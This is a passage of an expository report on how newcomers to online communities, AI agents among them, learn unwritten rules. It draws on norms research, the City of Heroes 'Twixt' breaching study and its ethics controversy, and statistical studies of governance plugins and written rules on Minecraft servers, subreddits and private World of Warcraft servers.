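# Learning unwritten community rules: evidence from online games and other self-governing online communities

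## Coded rules, written rules and customs

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig, build and farm in a world made of blocks. Anyone with a spare computer can host a shared copy of that world, known as a server, and its players often run it themselves. Suppose a new player on such a server comes across a field of ripe wheat that somebody else planted. The newcomer's character is hungry, the owner is offline, and there is no sign about whether passers-by may harvest. The members might not mind a harvest as long as the newcomer replants the seed, or they might consider it theft.

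The field is an invented example, but game servers, guilds, forums and wikis all depend partly on unwritten expectations that every newcomer has to learn. An AI agent that joins a human group, whether to play on a server or to answer questions in a forum, is in the same position as this player, because its instructions cannot list customs that the members have never put into words. A wrong guess can offend people or do damage, and a system that joins many groups at once can repeat the same mistake in all of them.

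### Three kinds of rule

A coded rule is a limit built into the program so that nobody can do the forbidden thing. For example, an administrator can install an add-on, called a governance plugin, that stops everyone except the owner from breaking blocks on a claimed plot, so the newcomer can't harvest the wheat. A written rule is one that a community or company has published, whether or not anybody enforces it, such as a line on the server's website against taking other people's crops. A custom is an expectation that members hold and enforce without having written it down. Without a plugin or a published rule, members may still expect visitors to leave the field alone and think badly of those who don't.

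The division used here is adapted from *The Demarcation Problem in Multiplayer Games*, in which Carter, Gibbs and Arnold sort the rules of online games into coded, formal and informal. In the shooting game Team Fortress 2, the code does not let players shoot their own teammates. In Battlefield 3, players can run a program that aims the gun automatically, but the official rules forbid it. No official rule covers "camping", lying in wait in one spot for easy kills, but players may condemn it. Carter and colleagues call a rule formal if somebody with authority sets it and can punish those who break it. They therefore count as formal the rules that one role-playing community in World of Warcraft wrote for itself, since its officers could expel a member who broke them. This report instead separates rules by whether they are written, which is more useful for a newcomer, who can read a published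 list whoever wrote it but has to discover everything else by other means.

Customs can also be unsettled, as the main case in the same study shows. The developer of EVE Online, a game of spaceships and rival alliances, permits scams and theft among players as long as nobody exploits a technical fault. Players broadly agree that treachery is part of the game, but they did not agree on whether it was acceptable in tournaments. In the final of the ninth Alliance Tournament, in 2011, a team called Outbreak, which turned out to be HYDRA RELOADED's second team, was close to beating HYDRA when it changed tactics and let HYDRA's one remaining high-damage ship destroy Outbreak's ships one by one.

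Carter and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and sorted all 225 comments under the official video of the match. Defenders wrote that no rule forbade what the teams had done and that this was what EVE was like. Critics answered that a tournament is a sport with its own expectations, and that throwing a final violates its spirit. The developer, CCP Games, ended the argument by annulling the result and banning players from both teams, less for the thrown match than for entering two teams that practised together. It also wrote new rules for later tournaments. Even a player who knew the customs of ordinary EVE perfectly would not have known what to do in that final. The comments are good evidence of the arguments people made, but not of how many players held each view, because commenters select themselves. The interviewees also thought the interviewer belonged to an alliance that encourages treachery,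 which may have affected their answers.

### Rule in form and rule in use

Practice can drift away from a written rule. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how farmers and other users of shared resources govern themselves, used a distinction between the rule in form, which is the text, and the rule in use, which people actually follow and enforce. Ostrom and Basurto (2011) point out in *Crafting analytical tools to study institutional change* that many rules are unwritten, that many written laws go unobserved, and that researchers often do not know which rules people accept in their daily dealings.

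Ostrom and Basurto also say that where no rule of any kind exists, each person may take any physically possible action and keep whatever they can obtain and defend. The wheat would then belong to whoever gets to it first. The missing sign is therefore ambiguous, because the server may have no rule about crops, or a rule so well known that nobody needs to write it down.

Outsiders have made harmful mistakes by failing to recognise customs as rules. Rice farmers in Bali shared irrigation water through a religious system that priests monitored and enforced. Agricultural scientists and government officials saw the rituals as superstition, not as irrigation rules, and when the government demanded more rice, they urged the farmers to grow three crops a year. Some farmers changed their practice, and disastrous pest outbreaks followed. Ostrom and Basurto report that the old timetable had been controlling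 pests as well as coordinating water use, and the experts had to reverse their advice.

EVE Online is the opposite case, with a written rule that players don't follow in practice. Its terms of use forbid players to abuse, harass or threaten one another, but de Zwart and Humphreys (2014) observe in *The Lawless Frontier of Deep Space* that an ordinary session of play would usually violate these terms, because alliances use abuse and threats to drive rivals out of territory. Players can routinely break the terms partly because they are a contract between each player and the company, so only the company can enforce them, and most game companies have neither the resources nor the inclination to intervene in quarrels between players. EVE's company, CCP, does sometimes act on the ban. It suspended a well-known member of the game's player council for thirty days over remarks about another player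 made outside the game, citing the terms of service.

Legal scholars meet the same problem with statutes. Cole (2017), in *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, distinguishes cases where the law more or less matches the working rule, cases where social norms amend the law, and cases where the law and the working rule have no evident relation. Cole adds that a rule need not be enforced every time, but at some low level of enforcement it no longer makes sense to call it a rule, and Cole doubts that anyone can say objectively where that level lies. For the study of online communities, the important quantity is the enforcement rate, the probability that a violation is visibly sanctioned.

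*Concluding thoughts* warns that the contrast between rules in form and rules in use tempts social scientists to dismiss written rules as insignificant. It prefers another of Ostrom's ideas, working rules, which are the rules people would cite if fellow participants asked them to justify what they had done. People do cite written rules to justify themselves, as the defenders of the thrown final did when they said that nothing in the rules forbade it.

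### What people do and what they approve of

Suppose the newcomer waits by the field and sees three players take some of the wheat. This is evidence of what people there usually do, which psychologists call a descriptive norm, but not yet of what they think people should do, which is called an injunctive norm. In a broader sense that suits online communities, a norm is any shared standard of what is permitted, written or not, that members back with approval or disapproval. Members may not back a descriptive norm in this way.

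The terms owe much to Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), who tested the distinction in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* by studying littering. They put handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital garage that had no bins, and watched what 139 returning visitors did with them. When the experimenters had littered the floor beforehand, 41 percent of the visitors dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11 percent when they had swept it clean. Disapproval of littering was presumably the same in both conditions, but visitors saw different evidence of what other people had done. The gap was wider when an accomplice dropped a handbill in front of the visitor (54 percent on the littered floor, 6 percent on the clean one) than when the accomplice merely walked past (32 and 14 percent). Cialdini and colleagues infer that the accomplice's act drew attention to the floor,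 and so to what most people had done there.

The evidence for the first part of this result is stronger than for the second. The fall from 14 to 6 percent in the clean garage was not statistically significant. Neither was a similar fall in a second experiment on an amusement-park path, where 18 percent of people littered when the path was clean and 10 percent when it had a single handbill on it. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again mattered, but even one piece of litter could lead people to drop more. Either way, traces of what others have done influence people even when most people disapprove of it, so a newcomer who copies the three harvesters may be copying theft.

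### Why a habit can look like a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, builds both kinds of information into one definition. A rule of behaviour is a social norm in a group, for a given type of situation, if enough members meet these conditions:

- They know that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of this type.
- They prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it (Bicchieri calls this an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). For some people the second belief must include the prospect of a sanction.

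The condition after "provided" distinguishes a norm from other reasons for the same behaviour. To test whether a player leaves the wheat alone because of a norm, one can ask what that player would do on learning that everybody else harvests freely and nobody minds. If the player would then start harvesting, they were following a norm; otherwise they have some other reason, such as a private moral conviction or habit. Bicchieri's example of a habit is brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everybody does and would keep doing whatever the neighbours did.

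The trouble is that the hypothetical question has no visible answer. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, work through this for child marriage. Parents may marry off young daughters because schooling is expensive, because it has always been done, because they think it morally right, or because they believe that other families do it and expect it of them. Counting marriages does not reveal which. (Bicchieri and colleagues call the second of these a "custom", a different sense from the one used for online communities, where the members' expectations are the whole point.)

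Players on two Minecraft servers could leave their neighbours' crops alone for months for different reasons. On one server, every player has a farm and more wheat than anybody can eat. On the other, players would gladly take the wheat but know that the others would be angry. Complete recordings of play on the two servers might look identical until food ran short. Then players on the first server would start harvesting each other's fields without complaint, while players on the second would hold back or get into trouble.

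Prohibitions are especially hard to see because nothing happens when people obey them. A norm can even shape behaviour while nobody visibly complies with it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt, and who hunted alone to avoid having to share. An observer would have recorded very little giving and repaying, even though the norm of reciprocity was the reason they mended their roofs at night.

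A player who harvests another player's field and replants it gives up a seed and a little time, and somebody else gets the benefit. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that where everyone's interests coincide, as in choosing a side of the road to drive on, it can be enough for people to expect that others will comply. Where following a rule requires a sacrifice, the compliance of others is also an opportunity to free-ride, so people must also believe that others expect them to comply. Strangers who regularly replant each other's wheat therefore seem to be better evidence of a norm than players who stick to their own well-stocked farms, though ordinary generosity would look much the same.

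### The evidence open to a newcomer

A newcomer to a community has to work out which behaviour its norms govern, to whom and when each norm applies, and what happens to those who break it (*The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020). *Learning and enforcing a cultural consensus in online communities* (2022) lists the usual sources of this information in online groups: other members' behaviour and its consequences, codes of conduct, and feedback from moderators, the members who can remove content or punish others. If we add explanations given on request, a newcomer has five kinds of evidence: compliant behaviour, sanctions on others, sanctions on oneself, written rules, and explanations.

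Compliant behaviour means acts that stay within the norm and so draw no sanction. It is usually the most plentiful evidence, but among the weakest. For example, if fifty players walk past the wheat without taking any, they may be respecting a custom or may just not need food.

A sanction is any response that marks an act as wrong, such as a rebuke, exclusion, a removed comment or a ban. Seeing someone else sanctioned helps an onlooker distinguish what members disapprove of from what they seldom do, but only if the onlooker recognises the sanction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* (2011) illustrates the difficulty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Refusing to cooperate is both the offence and the only way to punish it, so an observer cannot tell the two apart from the moves alone. Similarly,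 a player tearing up a neighbour's field could be a vandal or could be retaliating for an earlier theft. If few violations are punished, a newcomer who watches for one evening will probably see harvests without rebukes and wrongly conclude that harvesting is fine.

The newcomer could also take the wheat and see whether anyone objects. Bicchieri remarks that people can learn many uncodified prohibitions, such as the one against staring at passers-by, only by trial and error. An advantage of being sanctioned directly is that the newcomer knows exactly what they did beforehand. It may still be unclear which part of the act offended: taking the wheat, failing to replant, or not asking first. The owner has also lost a crop, and on a strict server the newcomer may be banned.

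Written rules take much less effort to consult, though EVE's terms of use suggest some reservations. According to the lecture notes *Regulation and Prosocial Norms*, explicit guidelines help most when members are unsure what others find acceptable, but a prominent notice may also convey that people do not always follow it. For example, a large sign against stealing wheat suggests that somebody has been stealing it.

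Finally, the newcomer can ask in the chat. An answer can reveal what members expect of each other, which their behaviour doesn't show, and it comes close to Ostrom's working rules. But members can be wrong about one another. The encyclopedia's entry on social norms describes a survey in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Similarly, whoever answers the question about the wheat might describe a strict ban that few members personally care about. On Bicchieri's account, the ban would still be real as long as enough members obeyed it because they believed the others cared.

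## City of Heroes: a player who followed the game's rules and broke its customs

City of Heroes was an online role-playing game in which players invented a superhero, or a supervillain in the companion game City of Villains, and fought computer-controlled enemies, often in groups. David Myers, a media professor at Loyola University in New Orleans, had played it since its release in 2004, mainly as a hero called Twixt. When the company added an area for combat between players, Myers began using a tactic there that the software allowed and the company never punished, although it broke the players' own custom. Myers (2010) describes how the other players responded in *Play Redux*. Many of them later published their own accounts, which differ from his in important ways.

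### Breaching a custom by playing to win

Myers presents the project as a variation on the breaching experiments of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. In the 1960s Garfinkel had students break everyday conventions and record how the people around them tried to restore order. In one exercise, students behaved at home as if they were polite lodgers, and their bewildered families demanded to know what was wrong. Such reactions reveal conventions that people rely on but seldom state.

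An experimenter in ordinary life has no independent rulebook to compare these conventions with, whereas an online game's program determines what each player can do and what counts as winning. Myers reasoned that where the game's rules differ from the players' etiquette, a player can breach the etiquette just by playing to win.

The new area, Recluse's Victory, opened in 2006 for the most advanced characters. Heroes and villains could attack each other there and compete for seven fortified platforms called pillboxes. To capture one, a side had to destroy its four gun turrets and then operate a control in the middle. According to the CoHTitan wiki, a side won the zone by capturing six of the seven, after which a countdown of up to five minutes began and the pillboxes became neutral again. Myers (2007), in *Self and selfishness in online social play*, reported that most visitors largely ignored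 the pillboxes and came for unrestricted fights or to earn rewards unrelated to fighting other players.

Each side entered the zone through a base guarded by security drones. A drone instantly destroyed any opponent who came close and sent them back to their own base at the other end of the map. Characters could also acquire a power that teleported a distant opponent to their side. A hero who stood beside a friendly drone and used this power on a villain could get rid of the villain without a fight. Players called this "droning". It earned no points, but the victim had to cross the whole zone to rejoin the action, which was useful when villains outnumbered heroes. Players also teleported opponents into crowds of ordinary computer-controlled enemies.

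Twixt used both tactics whenever they helped. Myers began on the Champion server, created a similar character on Infinity several months later, and moved Twixt to a third server, Freedom, in late 2007. On each server, Twixt played to win the zone and ignored the etiquette, while Myers collected chat messages, private messages and forum posts. Myers describes about a year of play, although the dated messages in the book run from October 2006 to March 2008.

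### From advice to threats

Other players gently told Twixt during the first few sessions that this way of playing was unwelcome, according to *"gamer" professor conducts sociological study* (Vargas, 2009), a newspaper report that a forum member reposted. When advice failed, players petitioned the game's publisher, NCsoft, to ban Twixt, and complained on the game's public forums. Groups of villains ambushed Twixt while fellow heroes stood by. Insults followed, many about Twixt's intelligence, age or mental health.

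About three months after Myers began using these tactics, Twixt droned a respected member of Twixt's own "supergroup" (the game's equivalent of a guild) who was playing a villain at the time. The group's leader expelled Twixt in a short private message. Myers had known some of these people for years, and none of them made up with Twixt afterwards. Players also pressured possible allies by publicly asking why they were helping Twixt. For long periods, players in the zone shared the aim of killing Twixt and hardly cared about the pillboxes.

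Some players threatened to sabotage Myers's computer or to kill Myers in real life. On forums, people accused Twixt of sexual crimes and tried unsuccessfully to find out the player's real name and address. The responses did not escalate steadily, since the earliest dated message in the book, from October 2006, is part of an exchange that contains a death threat.

### What the company punished and what the players punished

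NCsoft tolerated Myers's tactics, but players enforced their own custom against them with messages that broke the company's written rules. Droning led to many petitions but no punishment. The licence agreement prohibited obscene language in chat, and players could have somebody punished for it. Myers reported the worst abuse and told Vargas that the company had acted appropriately. Players who sent extreme messages tended to do so only once, which Myers attributed to punishment by the company.

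Myers took the moderators' inaction as confirmation that the game's rules allowed droning. Two forum threads offer some support for this. *I think this is bad!* reproduces a ruling by the developers that teleporting an opponent into computer-controlled enemies was not "griefing" (playing to spoil the game for others). The developers reasoned that such enemies were a hazard of combat zones and that players had ways to protect themselves. The ruling did not mention drones, but a player in 7thCynic's thread *'Twixt'?* recalled a developer saying that droning was valid too.

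The company may also have stayed silent because it saw droning as a minor design flaw. One commenter on The Alexandrian, a games blog, wrote that the developers had acknowledged droning as a flaw in the zone's design. According to the commenter, the drones were there to prevent players from ambushing new arrivals, and the developers thought the side effect didn't justify the work of fixing it. Another commenter pointed out that moderators may appear to allow something that the designers would change if they had time.

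The company also tended to deal with unpopular uses of teleportation by changing the software. Massively's *The five most annoying griefs in CoX, and how they were quashed* (2008) reports that players by then had to give permission before a teammate could teleport them, and that the designers had altered the scenery so that nobody could trap an opponent inside it. The article also lists droning as a grief, although it calls the tactic technically legitimate. Droning was still possible, but by 2008 the designers had stopped drones from giving their victims "debt", a penalty that slowed a character's later progress.

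A newcomer who saw that droning went unpunished could correctly conclude that it would not get them banned, but not that other players accepted it. The official position was a poor guide to custom in both City of Heroes and EVE Online. Players in Recluse's Victory rejected a tactic that the game allowed, while EVE Online players ignored a prohibition in the company's terms of use.

### What an observer could have learned

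Myers concludes that the social order among players worked almost independently of the game's rules and mainly served to preserve itself. When the rules threatened that order, players ignored them and tried to silence or expel anybody who insisted on them. Myers also writes that people could learn the players' values only by being or becoming members of the established community.

Myers's own evidence does not fit this last claim very well. Twixt was an established member with friendships going back years, and needed only a few sessions to find out that people disliked droning. It was harder to work out exactly what the rule was, because opponents named different offences. They said that droning took no skill, that it was cowardly and that Twixt was a griefer. Others had more practical complaints. A player called iltat objected in 7thCynic's thread that Twixt pulled people out of fights already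 under way, and that victims could need three hours of play to work off their debt.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the offence was wasting people's time, droning should have become more acceptable when drones stopped causing debt, and teleporting people into ordinary enemies, which still caused debt, should have been worse. But the message expelling Twixt suggests the opposite, because the leader said the offended member cared only about the drones, not the ordinary enemies or the debt. If the offence was interrupting a fight, it should have been fine to drone a villain who was alone at a pillbox.

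It is also possible that players objected mainly to repetition. In the thread *PVP Abuse or not, where to draw the line?*, Ban_Sidhe asked what counted as abuse in the same zone. One player considered nearly anything the game permits legitimate. A second admitted to having droned people, and thought it valid but underhand and not something to do repeatedly. A third objected to doing it even once. Ban_Sidhe would tolerate almost anything except repeatedly hunting down a beginner, and went to great lengths to spoil the game for two people who had done so. An observer who saw only this retaliation could easily have thought Ban_Sidhe was the one breaking the custom.

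Some of the sanctions are better evidence of a custom than others. In the 2007 paper, Myers writes that players who lost a fight in these zones routinely blamed a slow connection, unfair power-ups or an unbalanced game. So defeated villains would probably have accused Twixt of lacking skill whether or not there was a custom against droning. Disapproval from heroes is more informative, because droning helped their side. The expulsion is probably the best evidence, because the group gave up a successful member and had nothing obvious to gain.

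Even so, the custom was contested. Myers reports that some players who saw Twixt succeed copied the tactics, usually with the backing of a group that also opposed cooperative play in a competitive zone. Others who relied on teleportation were treated as harshly as Twixt and either changed how they played or left. This suggests that players could be punished for the tactic even without Twixt's reputation, but Myers gives no numbers for either group. A newcomer who joined the imitators would have seen droning treated as normal. One player in the thread *College Professor paid to Greif PvPers* was puzzled by the anger because they had heard on every visit to a combat zone that there were no rules.

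The abuse from other players showed how strongly they disapproved, but as the conflict went on it also made it harder for Myers to find out why. When Myers eventually tried to discuss the zone's rules in chat, players replied that there weren't any, or that they didn't care. Opponents also flooded Twixt's private channels with so many messages that Myers often had to switch off the game's communication functions.

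The same combat zones had another custom that was much easier to learn. Players sometimes gathered for an event called Fight Club, where all other fighting stopped so that pairs could duel. Myers reports that duellists had to stand and fight without outside help or power-ups, and that nobody could attack a spectator without permission. One participant posted the spectator rule on the forum. If an outsider interrupted, the whole audience attacked that person at once, so an onlooker could easily see which act had provoked the response. Sanctions for droning, by contrast, came from only some players, often long afterwards, and were mixed up with other grievances.

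### Disputes over what happened

Many players denied that Twixt had simply been following the rules. Iltat, who had fought both with and against Twixt, wrote that people did fight each other in the zone and that Twixt was unpopular for exploiting loopholes and mocking the victims. Iltat also said Twixt died often, whereas Myers reports being killed no more than once or twice on most nights. DarkMaster published a letter to Myers in *Myers (Twixt) Behavioral CoX Study* that compared droning to using a legal loophole to escape a responsibility. According to the letter, anybody could pick up the teleportation power, but building a character that could win a fight took talent, and players treated Twixt as a cheat because they recognised the difference.

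Myers replied that droning was not typical of Twixt's play, and that the study discussed it because the critics had focused on it. Myers cited combat logs with a typical total of 24 villains killed, one death and 84 pillboxes taken. The kills excluded those by drones or other computer-controlled characters. Myers added that nobody could win the zone by standing next to the drones at the hero base. According to the book, Twixt won the zone hundreds of times, while opponents may have won it fewer than twenty times over the same period.

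The logs are good evidence against the charge that Twixt couldn't fight, but they make the experiment harder to interpret. If droning was a small part of what Twixt did, some of the hostility may have been a response to something else. Broken Toys' *Transgressive Behavior*, a blog post critical of Myers, reproduces taunts by Twixt and a list of defeated opponents that Twixt had posted publicly. The post also accuses Myers of wrongly claiming that droning carried no penalty. Its author later added that drones might no longer cause debt, but ordinary enemies still did.

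The most detailed complaint comes from a player who used the zone to gain experience quickly and had no interest in fighting other people. In Artic_Chill_44's thread *Regarding Twixt*, this player describes being killed hundreds of times in late 2006. Most heroes killed them once or twice, and nearly all the rest stopped when asked. Twixt gave up capturing pillboxes to pursue them, kept at it for months, and made up rhymes about how badly they played. The player cried on several nights. They accepted that Twixt was entitled to attack, and admitted saying offensive things to make attackers go away. Others in the thread replied that the player could have gone somewhere else.

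If this account is accurate, the zone had a second custom of leaving people alone if they asked. Twixt broke that too, and the anger about it would be hard to separate from the anger about droning. A better test would have compared characters who droned opponents rarely and politely with characters who hounded and taunted people but never used a drone.

Twixt also tried to enforce an unwritten rule. In a post attributed to Twixt in 7thCynic's thread, the writer condemns "farming" (using the zone just to collect experience) as contrary to the game's design and spirit, and argues that a few farmers could keep everyone else from using the zone's limited equipment. A chat log in the same thread shows Twixt insulting a farmer. Critics called this hypocritical, because the software allowed farming just as it allowed droning. Twixt's opposition to farming is at least hard to reconcile with the description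 of Twixt as someone who followed only the explicit rules.

Another participant in that thread doubted that this was a breaching experiment. Garfinkel's students mostly did strange but fairly harmless things, whereas Twixt cost other people time and progress. The participant compared this to emptying sewage over the neighbours' houses and then concluding from their anger that they are intolerant. I find the objection largely convincing as a criticism of Myers's conclusion about repressive communities. It matters less for the question of whether a custom existed, because people can have customs against harmful acts as well as harmless ones.

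Myers reports similar early reactions to Twixt on all three servers, but this agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. The servers shared public forums, and Twixt's notoriety grew with each move, so some players on the later servers had probably formed an opinion of Twixt before they met the character. Several players in 7thCynic's thread say they had never heard of Twixt, and one of the newspaper's commenters described the character as a minor annoyance to a small group of people who fought other players.

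Myers also chose what Twixt did, took part in the quarrels, and selected and interpreted the messages, with no second observer to check any of this. It is unclear how far Myers planned the experiment in advance. According to the book, Myers at first only wanted to master the zone and did not expect such a fierce reaction, whereas Vargas reports that Myers created Twixt after spotting a research opportunity. Myers had also argued in the 2007 paper that play is fundamentally selfish and that group play is a form of social control, which is close to what the experiment then appeared to show. The critics had reasons to slant the story too, since many of them had lost to Twixt or taken part in the abuse. But both sides agree that the software allowed droning, that Twixt kept his account, and that many players strongly disapproved.

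### The cost to the other players

The players had not agreed to take part in a study. One of them wrote to Loyola University asking it to review the research, and according to a post in Artic_Chill_44's thread, the university forwarded the letter to the head of its ethics board. The poster thought Myers was probably safe on the question of consent unless the board considered his methods excessive, and encouraged the player Twixt had pursued to send in their account of what happened. Another player argued in 7thCynic's thread that someone who provokes strangers online cannot know which of them are already under severe stress or are abused children.

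The Alexandrian questioned why Myers's aims should have taken priority over everybody else's. Its author had some sympathy for Myers, because players of purely competitive games often call legitimate tactics "cheap". But people came to Recluse's Victory for several sensible reasons, and players who came for other reasons did not have to give way just because the software rewarded one of them. Game researchers also disagreed about the case. In *Twixt and Breaching Experiments in MMOs*, Bart thought that, research ethics aside, the argument was really about the need for a more precise vocabulary for different kinds of rules.

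## Minecraft and private World of Warcraft servers: comparing thousands of rule systems

Myers followed one combat zone closely, but a single case cannot show how much communities differ. Minecraft suits that question better, because thousands of amateurs run their own servers and each decides what visitors may do. Researchers have compared these servers by counting their software and written rules, which are much easier to collect than records of behavior.

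### How a player-run server works

In *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (2019), Frey and Sumner explain that a Minecraft server's administrator, the person who sets it up, pays the costs and by default makes every decision about how to govern it. Players who dislike the decisions have no formal say, but they can easily move to another server. Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019), in *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, treat the resulting competition among servers for players as a market substitute for participation in governance.

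A new server has almost no rules. Anyone who can log in can open any chest, cut down any tree and harvest any crop, so the software would let the newcomer from the earlier example strip the whole wheat field. Frey, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Governing online goods*, compare this starting point with what Ostrom and Basurto call the "state of nature", a list of what holds in a group that has made no rules of its own:

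1. The group has no formal positions.
2. Anyone can join.
3. Members can do whatever is physically possible.
4. Members act independently, and the constraints of the platform determine what their actions add up to.
5. Members can pass on any information through any channel they have.
6. Members can keep whatever they can get and defend.
7. Members can change anything that it is physically possible to change.

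A Minecraft server departs from the first default because it has an administrator from the start. In the Enfascination blog post *Bringing big data to the science of community*, which describes the research, Frey calls this a "tyrano-anarchy", with one ruler and no rules.

The administrator also has to divide the computer's limited capacity among players. The supplement to the preprint by Frey and Sumner (2018) cites recommendations of about a gigabyte of memory and one to three megabits per second of bandwidth for each player. A basic server can struggle with as few as two players. If the game responds slowly for even a few minutes, players leave. Vandals can slow it deliberately by lighting enormous fires or breeding more animals than the computer can handle.

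Administrators deal with these problems mainly by installing governance plugins. Volunteers had written almost 20,000 plugins of all kinds by 2016, although the 500 most popular accounted for nearly 90 percent of those in use. Lockette introduces private property by giving players storage that others cannot open. LogBlock keeps a public record of every change to the world. OpenInv lets an administrator secretly search a player's belongings and remove forbidden items. Other plugins ban players, detect cheating or run markets.

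Frey and Sumner count each governance plugin as one rule, but only some plugins contain coded rules. Lockette contains a coded rule against stealing from a locked chest. With LogBlock, a player can still steal, but other players can find out who did it. The thief faces a sanction only if somebody checks the record and objects. OpenInv is useful only to someone who has some idea of which belongings are forbidden, which may come from a written rule or from custom.

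### What larger and more successful servers had in common

Between November 2014 and November 2016, Frey and Sumner's program contacted about 370,000 servers several times a day. About 220,000 were offline, 70,000 did not last a month, and 75,000 did not report enough about how they were run. The remaining 5,216 were amateur servers that kept fairly close to the standard game.

Frey and Sumner measured a server's size by the maximum number of players the administrator allowed at one time, which was six or fewer on about half of the servers. They measured success by the server's "core group" in its best month, meaning the number of players who returned at least once a week for four consecutive weeks. They also counted each server's governance plugins, which averaged about two. The "scope" of the plugins is how many of three kinds of problem they address: bad behaviour, strain on the computer,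 and the use of goods inside the game, such as crops. Their "diversity" is how many of four types they include: communication, information, exchange and administrator control.

Most servers attracted hardly anybody. Only 35 percent ever had a core group larger than the administrator alone, fewer than 5 percent had one larger than four, and half lasted eight weeks or less. Frey's blog post puts the failure rate at 19 in 20. By that standard, four friends who play together every week would count as a failure even if they wanted no one else to join. On the other hand, the sample leaves out servers that closed within a month, so it understates how often people try to start a community and give up.

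The table shows how the plugins varied with size and success. The comparisons with size use only the 1,837 servers whose core group had more than one member. A "joint model" includes number, scope and diversity together.

| Feature | On servers with a higher player limit | Link with core group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of governance plugins | Higher | Positive on larger servers |
| Scope | Higher, but unclear in the joint model | Positive on larger servers, but not in the joint model |
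| Diversity | Higher, but lower in the joint model | Unclear, but negative on larger servers in the joint model |
| Plugins for administrator control | More | None found |
| Plugins for managing the computer | More | Positive on larger servers |
| Plugins against bad behaviour | More | Unclear |

Of the three general measures, only the number of plugins gives consistent results, and the relationship is modest. Each additional plugin was associated with a player limit about 6 percent higher, and adding the number of plugins to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 19 to 24 percent. The link with success depended on server size. By the study's rounded coefficients, an extra plugin was associated with practically no difference in the core group of regular players on a server with room for eight, but with roughly 5 percent more regular players on a server with room for about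 60.

Larger servers used more types of plugin, but apparently because they used more plugins overall. Among servers with the same number and scope of plugins, the larger ones used slightly fewer types. This does not fit very well with the theory Frey and Sumner set out to test, that institutions succeed by combining many kinds of rule.

Administrators of larger servers also installed more tools that extended their own power. Frey and Sumner conclude that communities benefit from a strong administrator, and suggest that players prefer servers where authority is concentrated. Frey also writes in a blog post that large communities do better the more they empower the administrator. However, Frey and Sumner found no link in their model between these tools and the size of the core group, on large servers or small ones. The evidence supports only the claim that administrators who plan for more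 players install more of these tools. Administrators already had complete control, so the tools may have done more to save them work than to change who was in charge.

On larger servers, plugins for managing the computer were associated with success. Plugins against bad behaviour were the most common kind, but servers with more of them did not have clearly larger core groups. Perhaps administrators install them after vandals arrive, in which case the worst-affected servers would have the most protection. Either way, an administrator who copied a successful server's plugins might copy its technical maintenance but learn little about how its members treat each other.

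### Did the rules cause the success?

Frey and Sumner acknowledge that their analysis is correlational but interpret it causally. They argue that a server cannot keep a large core group unless it has already solved its resource problems, because vandalism and slow responses drive players away and both get worse as more people join. They therefore treat good governance as necessary for a large core group, and infer what it requires from the plugins on successful servers.

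The first step is plausible, but the second does not follow, because plugins are only one way to solve these problems. An administrator with money can rent a faster computer, and one with trustworthy friends can invite only them. The supplement cites a study of small game teams in which 75 percent of teammates were friends or relatives offline. Such players can settle a dispute over a stolen crop in person.

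Popularity could also lead to more plugins. A server that becomes popular for some other reason attracts more vandals and puts more strain on the computer, and the administrator responds by installing plugins. The study compares plugins and players in the same month, so it cannot show which came first. Frey and Sumner mention this possibility, and also that a charismatic leader might both attract players and govern more actively. The model controls for a server's total number of plugins, which should remove some, but probably not all, of the difference between busy and idle administrators. Only about a tenth of servers publish a list of their plugins, and the administrators who do so are probably keener than most to recruit players.

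Later work has not settled the question. Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022), in *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, followed servers from the same survey over time and found that administrator and information plugins were associated with population growth. They point out that the plugins may have helped the population grow, or growth may have brought more people under those plugins. On Reddit, a discussion site whose members run their own forums, Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, found that a forum's size was the main predictor of whether it adopted rules. This makes it more likely that growth leads to rules, but rules may also lead to growth.

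### The same comparison on three platforms

Frey, Zhong and colleagues extended the comparison to 9,855 Minecraft servers, 67,462 subreddits and 45 private World of Warcraft servers. The private servers are copies of the game that players run without the company's permission. Their administrators cannot rely on the company to deal with cheats, settle disputes or publish terms of service, and they write many rules themselves. The median private server had 81 rule statements, compared with seven written rules for the median subreddit.

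The study tests whether more mature communities have more rules. It defines maturity by age, number of members and their activity, depending on the data available for each platform, which for World of Warcraft was only age. It counts written rules on Reddit and World of Warcraft, but plugins on Minecraft, where a single plugin can contain many rules. The totals therefore don't show which platform has the most rules, although comparisons within each platform are still meaningful.

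More mature communities generally had more rules. The pattern was clearest for size and participation, and stronger on Minecraft than on Reddit. The results for age were mixed. Older World of Warcraft servers had more rules, but age by itself made no clear difference on Minecraft and was associated with fewer rules on Reddit. The Reddit result may partly reflect how the researchers collected the rules. They used a fairly new feature for displaying rules, and many older subreddits still kept theirs in the forum's description. Unlike Frey and Sumner, the study takes no position on whether maturity leads to rules or the reverse.

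The models explained between 7 and 17 percent of the variation in the number of rules. Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026), in *Federating Governance*, found a similarly weak relationship on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. A server with ten times as many users had 34 percent more rules on average, but size and the number of connections to other servers explained very little of the variation. A newcomer who knows how large, old and busy a community is therefore cannot predict well how many rules it has, let alone what they are.

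Most of these communities were also nearly empty. On almost four-fifths of the subreddits, nobody posted five or more comments in the month the researchers examined. A subreddit like this can have a full list of written rules with nobody there to break or enforce them, so there is hardly any practice that could differ from the rules.

### Strategies, norms and requirements

The study also sorts rule texts by how strongly they are worded, using three classes from Ostrom's tradition of institutional analysis:

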